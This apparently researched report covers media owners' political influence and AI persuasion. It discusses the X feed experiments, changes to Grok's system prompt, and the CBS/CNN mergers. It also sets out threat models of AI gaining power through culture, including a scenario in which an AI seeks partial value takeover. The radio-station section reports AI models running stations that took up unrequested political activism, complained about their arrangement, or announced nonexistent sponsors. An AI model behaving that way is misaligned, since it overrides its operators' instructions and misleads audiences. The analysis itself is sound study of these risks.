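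Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 19.6% thought the investigations of Trump were unacceptable. An increase of 5.5 points implies a persuasion rate of about 7% if everyone used their assigned feed, or close to 10% if 15% of each group used the other feed, which is roughly what participants reported. These rates are at or just below the low end of the usual range for partisan news. However, they only measure changes in opinion, and switching feeds in either direction did not affect which party people identified with. The changes in opinion came almost entirely from Republicans and independents.

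Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants saw on each feed. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, though there were still nearly twice as many liberal posts. It had a much larger effect on news. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3% of the total, while posts from political activists and entertainment accounts increased. An owner could weaken the press this way without deleting any articles.

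The asymmetry probably comes from the accounts people follow. Participants who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing on a chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This could also explain why researchers found no effect on users' politics when they switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, since that test couldn't detect effects that remained after the algorithm was off.

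Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment differed from everyone else in personality, and so reacted differently. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but could not rule this out.

The experiment measured the algorithm's effect, not Musk's. It took place a year before he endorsed Trump, and Twitter's ranking favoured the right long before he bought the company. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a control group of nearly two million accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries in that study, the algorithm amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left. An algorithm built to hold people's attention could produce such a tilt without any political intent. An owner who likes the tilt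 can keep it by leaving the algorithm alone, without giving an order that someone could later discover.

Someone who wanted to use ranking politically could probably get larger effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed how those people felt about the other party, which the standard algorithm had not done in the 2023 experiment. The researchers used a browser extension without access to X's systems, so the company's own engineers could do the same far more easily.

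### One sentence in Grok's instructions

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Musk's AI company, which bought X in March 2025 and became part of SpaceX in 2026. People can ask it questions on X, where other users also see its answers. Like other chatbots, Grok receives a system prompt, a block of text from its developer, before the user's question.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

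On 14 May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in replies to unrelated questions. xAI's explanation, quoted by Neowin, was that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning and bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often made similar claims, but there is no public evidence that he ordered the change.

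Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised in response to add checks on employees, have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the system prompts so that the public could comment on every change. Heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the first published versions contained mostly technical instructions, and notes that xAI had not explained how an unauthorised person got such extensive access. One line told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". The political effect of such an instruction depends on whom the chatbot becomes sceptical of, even if the wording looks neutral.

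The next failure followed a deliberate change by xAI. In early July, after Musk complained that Grok relied too much on the established media, the company added a line to Grok's prompt instructing it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company deleted the line, apologised, and mainly blamed outdated instructions for leading Grok to imitate extremist posts on X. Because the prompt was now public, outsiders could see that the line had been added and then removed.

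The New York Times later put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A developer can apparently change a chatbot's politics within days but may not get the shift it wanted.

An owner who takes control of a newsroom may lose its journalists, as happened at the Hungarian site Index. A chatbot has no reporters who can refuse an assignment. One person with the right access can change its instructions, and the change takes effect in every conversation within minutes. Engineers can object or leak, as newspaper staff do, but far fewer engineers than newspaper staff need to know about such a change.

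The same arrangement makes the slant easier to investigate. A proprietor's phone call to an editor usually leaves no record, whereas xAI could date the May change almost to the minute. If the old and new prompts are public, anyone with access to the model can run the same questions thousands of times under each prompt and compare the answers.

This only works if the company publishes the prompt it actually uses. A slant can also come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model and leaves no written instruction to read, so outsiders can only look for it by testing the model's answers. The February and May changes were also clumsy. An instruction that made Grok slightly kinder to one party's tax plans would not have produced strange replies to unrelated questions, and users might never have looked for it.

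Ranking algorithms are harder to check. X published much of its code in March 2023, and readers quickly found that it labelled Musk's posts separately. Engineers said the label was only for statistics and removed it. But readers cannot work out which posts the algorithm will promote without the trained model and the users' data, which X kept private. Researchers therefore still need experiments on real users, which take years to publish. Gauthier and colleagues published their results from summer 2023 in February 2026.

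### The Ellisons buy CBS and a share of TikTok

David Ellison, a film producer, built his media group with the backing of his father Larry, the billionaire co-founder of the software company Oracle. In August 2025 David's company, Skydance, took over Paramount, which owns the CBS network.

The deal needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose chairman Trump had appointed. At the time, Trump was suing CBS over how its programme *60 Minutes* had edited an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in 2024. In July 2025 Paramount, still under its old owners, agreed to pay $16 million to settle, and the FCC approved the sale weeks later. Jameel Jaffer of the Knight First Amendment Institute called the lawsuit "extortionate" and said Paramount would have won (Axios, *Paramount agrees to settle Trump lawsuit for $16 million*, 2025). The head of CBS News and the executive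 producer of *60 Minutes* had already left, citing concerns about journalistic independence.

Skydance also promised the FCC that it would broadcast a variety of viewpoints, have no diversity programmes, and appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS News. The job went to Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of a conservative think tank. Ombudsmen are a common safeguard at newspapers, but they are more worrying when a government asks for one as a condition of a merger, since the complaints may come from the government's own supporters.

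Meanwhile, Oracle was part of a group buying into TikTok. A 2024 law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of its American business or close it. In January 2026 a new American company took over the business, with Oracle and two investment firms holding 15% each and ByteDance keeping 19.9%. Larry Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle, so his family's indirect stake is far too small to control TikTok. But Oracle stores the users' data and oversees security while the new company retrains the recommendation algorithm. If ranking affects opinions on TikTok as it did on X, access to the algorithm could matter more than Oracle's stake.

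### A merger case about cinemas and cable bills

Warner Bros. Discovery owned CNN, HBO and one of Hollywood's largest studios. Netflix had agreed to buy only the studio and the streaming business, which would have left CNN in a separate company. Paramount wanted the whole company and outbid Netflix in February 2026 with an offer worth about $110 billion, including debt.

The Justice Department investigated the merger for eight months and closed the case on 12 June. KPBS's *Justice Dept. approves Paramount's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery* (2026) reports that the department found no threat to competition in film, broadcast television or streaming. In an interview for Bloomberg's *Bonta Calls DOJ’s Statement on Paramount Deal ‘Shameless’* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the department of "picking winners and losers" and pointed to the Ellisons' closeness to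 Trump. The department denied that politics had played any part.

British regulators asked for commitments that the Justice Department had not. According to PYMNTS, they cleared the deal after the company promised, among other things, to keep the news on Channel 5, a British channel Paramount owns, editorially independent of CNN International and CBS News for five years.

California and 11 other states sued to block the merger on 13 July under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans mergers that may substantially reduce competition. The Plaintiff States' *Paramount Complaint* (2026) alleges that the merger would combine two of the five largest film distributors and leave four companies with over 85% of widely released films. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger* (2026) adds that the merger would combine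 two of the five major owners of basic cable channels.

These arguments are about ticket prices and cable bills, not whether one family should own both CBS News and CNN. An American court hearing a section 7 case considers competition. It does not consider influence over public opinion, which British regulators examined when Murdoch bid for Sky. Two news channels can be small competitors in advertising and still together hold a large share of many viewers' attention. Adding CBS to CNN raises the owner's score on Andrea Prat's media power index by more than it raises the owner's attention share.

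The states succeeded at first. A judge halted the merger on 20 July, and four days later the companies agreed not to close it until June 2027 or a court ruling, whichever came first. Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in The Vindicator (2026) that the delay reduced the concern that a "politicized Paramount" would control CNN during the midterm elections. But the deal closed four weeks before the vote.

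Paramount had promised Warner's shareholders about $7 million for each day of delay after 30 September. The states were under pressure too. Fischer (2026) reports in *Paramount reaches historic settlement with states, clearing way for WBD deal* that the Justice Department supported Paramount's request that the states post a bond to cover the cost of the delay. Californian politicians also feared that Paramount would move jobs elsewhere.

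The two sides settled on 21 September. Grantham-Philips and Sisak (2026), in *States settle lawsuit over Paramount-Warner merger*, list what the company promised:

- 30 film releases a year for two years, then 32 a year for three
- at least $1.5 billion of extra spending on American film production over five years
- separate negotiations for Paramount's and Warner's basic cable channels for five years
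- a News Editorial Independence Board for CBS and CNN

If Paramount misses the film target, it must sell Miramax, a smaller studio, and pay $30 million per missing film into union health and retirement funds. An owner's interference with the news is much harder to prove in court than a missed film target, and the states left most of the work of proving it to the new board.

The board will have five current or retired journalists, with no more than two from the same political party. Its duties include writing editorial principles and resolving disputes between journalists and management (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *CNN now has a new owner*). But the company's directors, chaired by David Ellison, will appoint the members and can remove them for cause. Colorado and Washington refused to sign this part of the settlement. Connecticut's attorney general had wanted Paramount to sell both news organisations.

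Critics called the board both too intrusive and too weak. *Paramount bends the knee to Rob Bonta* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, accuses the states of having "weaponized" antitrust law to obtain film quotas and supervision of the news. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The CNN “independence board” is a worthless, First Amendment nightmare* calls it a weak half-measure and a constitutional problem. Both objections could be right, since a board can be too weak to restrain an owner and still set a precedent for officials who want a say in coverage. Selling CNN would have avoided both problems, because nobody would have had to supervise its journalism.

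### What has changed at CBS and CNN

In October 2025 Paramount, which owns CBS, bought The Free Press, an opinion and news site, and made its founder, Bari Weiss, editor-in-chief of CBS News. In December Weiss postponed a *60 Minutes* report hours before it was due to air. The report was about CECOT, a prison in El Salvador to which the Trump administration had sent deported migrants. Weiss said it needed more work and more effort to get administration officials on camera. CBS broadcast it four weeks later, largely unchanged except for added statements from the administration. The limited changes are hard to reconcile with the claim that the report wasn't ready, though the delay was far from suppression.

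The reporter, Sharyn Alfonsi, believes the decision was political. She writes in *When the Watchdog Doesn't Bark* that the ombudsman never contacted her about the delay and that CBS later chose not to renew her contract. Her account is one side of a dispute with a former employer and does not prove why she lost her job. Her complaint about the ombudsman is more useful, because a check on bias that does nothing in such a public case will probably do little in less publicized ones.

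Alfonsi thinks the new board will be just as weak and says it has no authority over any editorial decision. That may be too harsh, since the court documents give the board power to resolve disputes, but its members still depend on the company. She would prefer something like the committee that Murdoch accepted when he bought *The Wall Street Journal* in 2007, which had real powers over the dismissal of top editors. But within months the paper's managing editor resigned under pressure, and the committee's members learned of it only afterwards.

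Almost all claims about how the merger will affect CNN are still predictions. Skydance kept Mark Thompson as editor-in-chief, separate from Weiss, and he told staff he would have the same responsibilities as before. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had said "the sooner David Ellison takes over that network, the better". His remark is good evidence of what the administration hoped for, but not that Ellison agreed to anything. In September 2026, with the sale almost complete, Trump barred CNN from the White House over its coverage.

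Ellison says the owners will leave the journalism alone. In *David Ellison Insists Corporate Will Stay Out of Editorial Decisions*, Knapp (2026) reports that when Ellison was asked in October how CBS News and CNN would work together, he called it a conversation for Thompson and Weiss. J. Christopher Hamilton of Syracuse University told Grantham-Philips that an owner can also exert influence through budgets and appointments. Choosing Weiss was one such appointment, so a promise not to interfere with individual stories covers only some of the ways an owner can exert influence.

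Ellison also has a commercial argument. He wants to reach the 70% of viewers who he says are on the centre-left or centre-right. Martin and Yurukoglu's results for Fox News give this argument some support, but existing viewers may leave, as some of Fox's did in 2020. If CNN moves to the centre and its audience falls, Ellison will have to decide how much money he is willing to lose on the plan.

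## AI systems as producers of culture and persuasion

David Ellison can choose who runs CBS News, and an engineer at xAI can change what Grok tells people about South Africa. In both cases a person decides what the audience gets. Some researchers worry that AI systems will produce so much of what people read, watch and talk to that the systems will shape what a society wants, whoever owns them. Experiments show that chatbots can change people's minds, but it is much less clear whether people outside an experiment would spend the time talking to them.

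### How AI could gain power through culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how culture could drift away from human interests without anyone plotting it. The paper treats culture as a population of ideas, habits, songs and beliefs that compete to be copied. Harmful ideas have always spread, but two things have limited the damage. An idea needs people to spread it, and they usually do so only if they get something from it. And a community that adopts a ruinous idea tends to fail, which ends the idea too.

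AI could weaken both limits in stages. First, AI systems make more of the culture, because they are cheap and can tailor a story to one person. They also offer company, with more patience than most friends. Then they select more of what people see, by recommending and summarising what others have made. Finally, they join the audience, reading and answering each other's work. An idea could then spread because AI systems handle it easily, even if it doesn't benefit people.

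Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then get models from other companies to adopt the same persona. The harm was small, but the persona had spread partly because AI models reproduce it so readily.

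The argument assumes that AI will be able to replace people in every cultural role, that competition will push companies and individuals to let it, and that people won't learn to resist in time. It depends most on AI becoming part of the audience, because as long as the audience is human, a song that nobody likes gets no listeners. A weaker version of the argument doesn't need AI in the audience, since AI could find addictive or extreme material faster than societies learn to cope with it, as has arguably happened with social media.

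In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, points out that human tastes change all the time, so an AI system with unusual aims might do better to promote its values openly. People who worry about such systems often expect them to hide their aims until they can take over the world. Grace's example is an AI that likes red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag, invent some slang, or, if it talked to billions of people a day, take the taste for granted in conversation.

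Seeking a small share of influence could be a better choice for an AI system than attempting a complete takeover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over completely, but could almost certainly gain 1% of the influence over what people value. If it cares about influence in proportion to its size, the modest plan is worth about ten times as much (0.01 against 0.001).

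This calculation assumes that a small share of influence would last, that shallow changes in taste would satisfy the system, and that the developer would leave the system alone. The last assumption is doubtful, because a company that finds its chatbot promoting red stripes can retrain it. Grace calls the argument "just a thought" and doesn't think the result would have to be bad. People might lose nothing if their symbols happened to please a machine. If the argument is right, an AI with odd values would be easier to spot than one that waited for a chance to act, although an AI that took its values for granted in conversation might go unnoticed for a long time.

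In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) builds on Kulveit and colleagues to argue that culture is the most dangerous route, because people may not notice a change in what they want, whereas they do notice when they lose a job or their vote stops counting. Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI systems displace people from producing, selecting, passing on and contesting culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer tell. Unlike media capture, it needs no owner or government in control.

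The last part of that definition makes the claim hard to test. If people complain about AI-made culture, they have not been captured, and if they don't complain, perhaps they have. Sahoo's proposed index gets around some of this, because it doesn't depend on what people notice:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

The index combines four measures, with weights that add up to one. Production is the share of widely consumed works that people made, weighted by the attention each work gets. Selection is the share of decisions about what to distribute that people make. Participation reflects how much people deal with each other rather than with AI, and diversity compares the variety of AI output with that of human culture. A falling index would show that AI was doing more, but it would take further evidence to show that people were worse off.

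Sahoo also treats it as established that social media algorithms have shifted elections, but the evidence is weaker than that. The experiment on X's feed changed some opinions but not which party people identified with. Cultural change may also get harder to forecast. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that AI models describe a culture ever more precisely but predict its course less well, because those models now take part in it.

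### What makes a chatbot persuasive

An AI system can't gain much influence through culture unless it can change minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) tested this on 76,977 British adults. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. The average effect, relative to people who had no such conversation, was a shift of 9.4 points toward the model's position.

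They also varied the models and their instructions across 707 issues to find out what made the difference.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
| --- | --- |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | +2.9 to +3.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
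| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | +0.4 |

The last row is surprising because much of the public worry has been about AI that targets each voter's weaknesses. Tailoring never added more than one point with any method tested.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model, a second AI model that scores possible replies, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would persuade the listener most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from 2024. Developers other than the largest companies can therefore build persuasive AI.

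Factual claims seemed to account for most of the persuasion. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the models became less accurate as they made more claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model and method moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, but nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

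The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one test, researchers told a model to make things up, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of saying a great deal very quickly. This leaves some hope for chatbots that are both persuasive and accurate, but a developer who cares only about persuasion has little reason to fix the errors.

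In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in an election. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the usual effect of a television advertisement. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

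Few Americans changed their views, perhaps because they had been arguing about Trump for nine years. In this study too, the models relied mainly on facts and became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more false claims.

### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including four world debating champions. Both tried to change the opinions of British survey participants in text conversations. The debaters chose the issues and had weeks to prepare, and the best human persuaders could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

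| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but this coaching didn't help them significantly.

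The AI's advantage was mostly speed. It replied almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

People were very poor at noticing errors. The number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A newspaper reader can compare two papers the next morning, but few people would check 37 claims during a ten-minute chat.

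AI could also get people to act. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. People who felt they had learned a lot changed their opinions more but were no more likely to sign. Predicting votes from experiments that measure only opinions is therefore risky. The opinion shifts in such experiments also can't be compared directly with the figures for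 Fox News or the *Sun*, because ten points on a scale of agreement is not the same as ten points of the vote.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effect disappears within months.

| Conversation | At first | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o on British politics (2025) | full effect | 36–42% of it after one month |
| AI against human experts (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
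| AI asking for donations (2026) | 21 pence in the pound | no detectable effect after 4.5 months |
| AI explaining Republican views to Democrats (2026) | 9.8 points of extra warmth | about a third of it after one week |

The last row comes from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), in which the conversations took only five minutes. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) similarly found that talking to an AI partner who broke the usual party stereotypes made people less polarised, but most of the effects did not last. One effect that did last came from talking to a partner who supported the other party but turned out to agree with the participant.

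The 1.9 points that remained after several months are impressive given that the human experts' effect had become too small to detect. Some people had evidently changed their minds and not just tried to please the researchers. But if a campaign used a chatbot in spring, little of the effect would remain by autumn.

Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN had similarly brief effects. But someone who consults a chatbot every day gets the same kind of repetition as a regular viewer of partisan television. None of these experiments followed people through months of daily conversation, so we don't know whether the effects would add up or level off, or whether people would become annoyed.

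### Attention and trust are scarce

Sceptics argue that these experiments skip the hardest part of persuasion, which is getting anyone to listen. In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were never in short supply and that most people see few of them because they stick to familiar outlets, so producing more would have little effect unless demand also grew. Even Bales (2025), who takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, accepts in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far, though he thinks this could change.

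Suppose a campaign invites a million voters to chat with its AI, and one in a hundred accepts. If those who accept move by 12.9 points at first and by 1.9 points in the long run, the average shift across all million voters is 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points in the long run. A less persuasive television advertisement could produce a larger average shift because people see it without having to accept an invitation.

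In 2025, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues found in experiments that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had seen either one. Accounting for voters' freedom to ignore the message, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot, against about $100 with ordinary campaign methods. But they concluded that campaigns could expand ordinary methods much more easily. The cost estimate comes from a simulation, so it depends heavily on how many people would really agree to chat.

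Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges and still get their full fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that they found the conversations interesting. However, unlike most voters, they had already agreed to take part in a paid study.

The other obstacle is distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they had reason to think it was politically biased. Readers of partisan newspapers seem to discount what they read in a similar way. An AI company that openly slants its chatbot may therefore lose much of the influence it hoped to gain.

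The best reply to the sceptics is that the most popular chatbots already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, and some ask about politics. These users come with a question, so nobody has to pay to reach them. A person who used to check three newspapers and now asks one assistant also gives that assistant a much larger attention share than any of the papers had.

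The evidence also suggests that distrust of AI offers little protection. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-made did not make it less persuasive. People seem to discount a chatbot because they think it is on the other side, not because it is a machine, so they would not discount one whose slant they didn't notice. The researchers therefore think that much of the power may go to the companies that supply the models and can decide which positions a model will argue for.

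The sceptics are probably right about AI systems that have to build an audience from nothing, but they are less convincing about assistants that people already use and believe to be neutral.

### Ninety thousand songs a day

Music is a good test of whether large amounts of AI-made culture find an audience. In October 2026 the streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on the busiest days, but these tracks made up only 1–3% of streams.

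Even this overstates how many people were listening. Deezer found that in 2025 up to 85% of the streams of AI-made tracks were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically upload large numbers of songs and have bots play them to collect royalties. If the 85% figure still applied in 2026, real people listening to AI-made tracks would account for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

Uploading a song costs almost nothing, so an uploader can make money from thousands of songs without a single fan. But listeners have limited time and already have favourite musicians, so doubling the number of songs doesn't double the time people spend on music. A source that nobody follows has an attention share of zero, however much it publishes. Fidesz had a similar problem in 2026, when it posted more than Tisza, including AI-made videos, but got less response.

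Sahoo's index weights works by the attention they get, so it would put AI's share of Deezer's new music at a very small figure, even though AI accounts for about half of new uploads on some days.

However, listeners' choices only partly explain the low share, because Deezer labels AI-made tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. Another service could fill its playlists with them, perhaps because they cost less in royalties, and people playing background music might not notice. This makes control over recommendations much more valuable than the ability to produce songs.

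Hugenberg's page service also relied on local papers that already had readers. An AI system would probably gain more influence by supplying established outlets, or by choosing what they recommend, than by starting 90,000 new ones. The material wouldn't have to be political, since in Italy years of quiz shows and soap operas were enough to affect how people later voted.

### Four radio stations

In December 2025 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that lets AI systems run real businesses, set up four internet radio stations, each run by a different AI model. *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that each model got $20 and an instruction to develop a radio personality and turn a profit. The models chose and bought the music, planned the programmes, spoke between songs, answered callers and managed the money. This made the stations a small example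 of an AI-run firm, although Andon Labs could still change the models or turn them off.

The AI agents' radio stations had almost no listeners for the first five months. Barrett Media's *Andon Labs Experiment AI Agents Aren't Ready for Radio* (2026) puts their combined revenue over roughly six months at a few hundred dollars. Google's Gemini made the only real sponsorship deal, selling a startup a month of advertising for $45.

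Then Andon Labs publicised the stations in May 2026, and thousands of people tuned in. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with help from ChatGPT, gives the company's figures from the launch to early July:

| Station | Model | Listening hours | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking Frequencies | Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 |
| Backlink Broadcast | Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 |
| OpenAIR | GPT | 4,300 | $586 |
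| Grok and Roll Radio | Grok | 2,400 | $505 |

Altogether, people listened for about 27,600 hours in under eight weeks, an average of some twenty listeners at any one time across all four stations. Many had come for the experiment rather than the music. The models could have bought advertising or written software to attract more listeners, but they mostly spent their earnings on more songs.

The stations had the same instructions but soon sounded very different. Gemini's was arguably the best in its first week, with warm introductions to familiar songs. Within four days it began to describe historical disasters and pair them tastelessly with songs. After describing a cyclone that killed an estimated 500,000 people, it played "Timber", a party song whose chorus is about something going down.

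In mid-December Andon Labs replaced this version of Gemini with a smaller one, and the broadcasts filled up with corporate jargon. The station first used the phrase "Stay in the manifest" on 6 January, and on 14 January it used the phrase 229 times. By February almost every announcement followed the same template.

The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that Claude's station turned to political activism. It named the victim of a shooting by US immigration officers in Minneapolis, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its money on protest songs. It also talked about unions and strikes, and then about its own working conditions. In a long broadcast on 4 March, it complained that the whole arrangement existed to make it go on performing, and it suggested real charities that work on immigration to its listeners. Andon Labs had set up automatic messages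 of encouragement to keep the station on the air, but these made its broadcasts more defiant. The station became more stable after Andon Labs switched to a newer version of Claude in April.

Grok had trouble separating its internal reasoning from what it should say on air. Mathematical notation appeared in its broadcasts, and for 84 days it repeated the same weather report every three minutes. It also announced sponsors that didn't exist. A newer version, installed in May, rarely spoke, and Andon Labs later paused the station.

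GPT's station hardly drifted. It talked about producers and release dates, and it mentioned real politicians or political organisations about once a day on average. Each of the other stations had several days with more than 100 such mentions.

Listeners found they could influence the stations too. According to Shimabukuro, Grok treated someone who had paid one dollar as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. A listener talked Gemini into playing a Nazi marching song, and the station later apologised. A station that sells its airtime for far less than Montesinos paid Peru's tabloids could serve anyone who calls, which is a different danger from a station with its own agenda.

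The trial shows that an AI system running an outlet can take up a political cause without anyone asking it to, and that different models behave very differently under the same instructions. It can't show how often this would happen, because each station ran only once and Andon Labs changed the models along the way. The instruction to develop a personality also encouraged some of the strange behavior.

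There is also no evidence that activism attracted listeners. Claude's station became the most popular only after a newer model had replaced the one that campaigned. Andon Labs thought the stations' simple software was partly to blame for their poor business results and later gave them better tools. It is hard to say how badly the models did without a comparison station run by a person with $20 and no listeners, since many people would also have started to sound odd after five months without an audience.

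### Has an AI sought power this way?

None of the experiments or field cases above shows an AI system seeking political power through culture on its own initiative. In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose the position and told the model to argue for it. People uploaded songs to Deezer and collected the royalties. People at xAI changed Grok's instructions, and Fidesz decided what its videos should show.

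The closest case is Claude's radio station, where Claude used its airtime for a political campaign that its instructions had not called for. But Claude sent listeners to other people's organisations, did nothing to gain allies or authority for itself, and tried to leave the air, which would have ended whatever influence it had. Andon Labs thinks the choice of cause was "probably arbitrary" and that different news would have led to a campaign about something else.

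This is reassuring about Grace's scenario, in which the system has aims it wants to advance. It is less reassuring about the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, which doesn't require such aims. A station that takes up causes at random can still affect its listeners, and if one model ran a thousand stations, many of them might take up the same cause at once.

A larger trial could distinguish between these possibilities. Andon Labs could start fifty stations with the same model, instructions and $20, but give them different news. If the stations took up unrelated causes, the drift would be mostly due to chance. If many of them came to argue that AI systems should have more authority, whatever news they were given, that would be evidence of AI influence-seeking.

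## Which warning signs and legal limits worked

Nobody has yet caught an AI system using an audience to gain political power on its own initiative, so the warning signs have to come from cases of human media owners. Six signs appeared in more than one of the cases covered so far.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | How long before power changed hands | Where little or nothing followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
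| Owner's wider business needs state favours | Berlusconi; Berezovsky; Gusinsky; Simicska | Berlusconi: 10 years before he took office. The others: about 5 years before they lost their position | Comcast, a regulated cable company that controlled NBC and MSNBC |
| Control of supply or distribution that rivals depend on | Hugenberg's news agency and page service; Simicska's billboards; Musk's X | Hugenberg: 6 years before he led a party. Simicska: about a year before his side won. Musk: 2 years before he worked in government | Meta and Google, which have founded no party and sought no office |
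| Legal exception for one owner | Berlusconi, 1984; KESMA, 2018 | 10 years before Berlusconi took office; 7 years before Orbán lost it | Murdoch, 1981, who never sought office. Nexstar, 2026: too early to tell |
| State advertising that follows loyalty | Peru, late 1990s; Hungary, from 2010 | Began after the government had won power. Fujimori lost it within a few years, Orbán after 16 | Poland, where the governing party lost in 2023 |
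| Removal of critical staff or rival owners | German radio, 1932; Peru, 1997; Russia, 2000–01; Hungary, 2014–20 | Hitler inherited German radio within months. Fujimori fell after 3 years, Orbán 12 years after the first removal. Putin stayed | *The Wall Street Journal*, 2008 |
| Owner's own party or candidacy | Berlusconi; Hugenberg | Berlusconi: 3 months. Hugenberg: 4 years, and he lasted 5 months in office | Beaverbrook and Rothermere, 1929–31; Musk, 2025 |

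Some warning signs appeared much earlier than others. Berlusconi's company depended on a prime minister's decree in 1984, ten years before he won an election, but he founded his party only three months before that election. State advertising and the removal of critics mostly appear once a government is in power, so they are better warnings that the government is becoming hard to vote out than that a media owner is about to win office.

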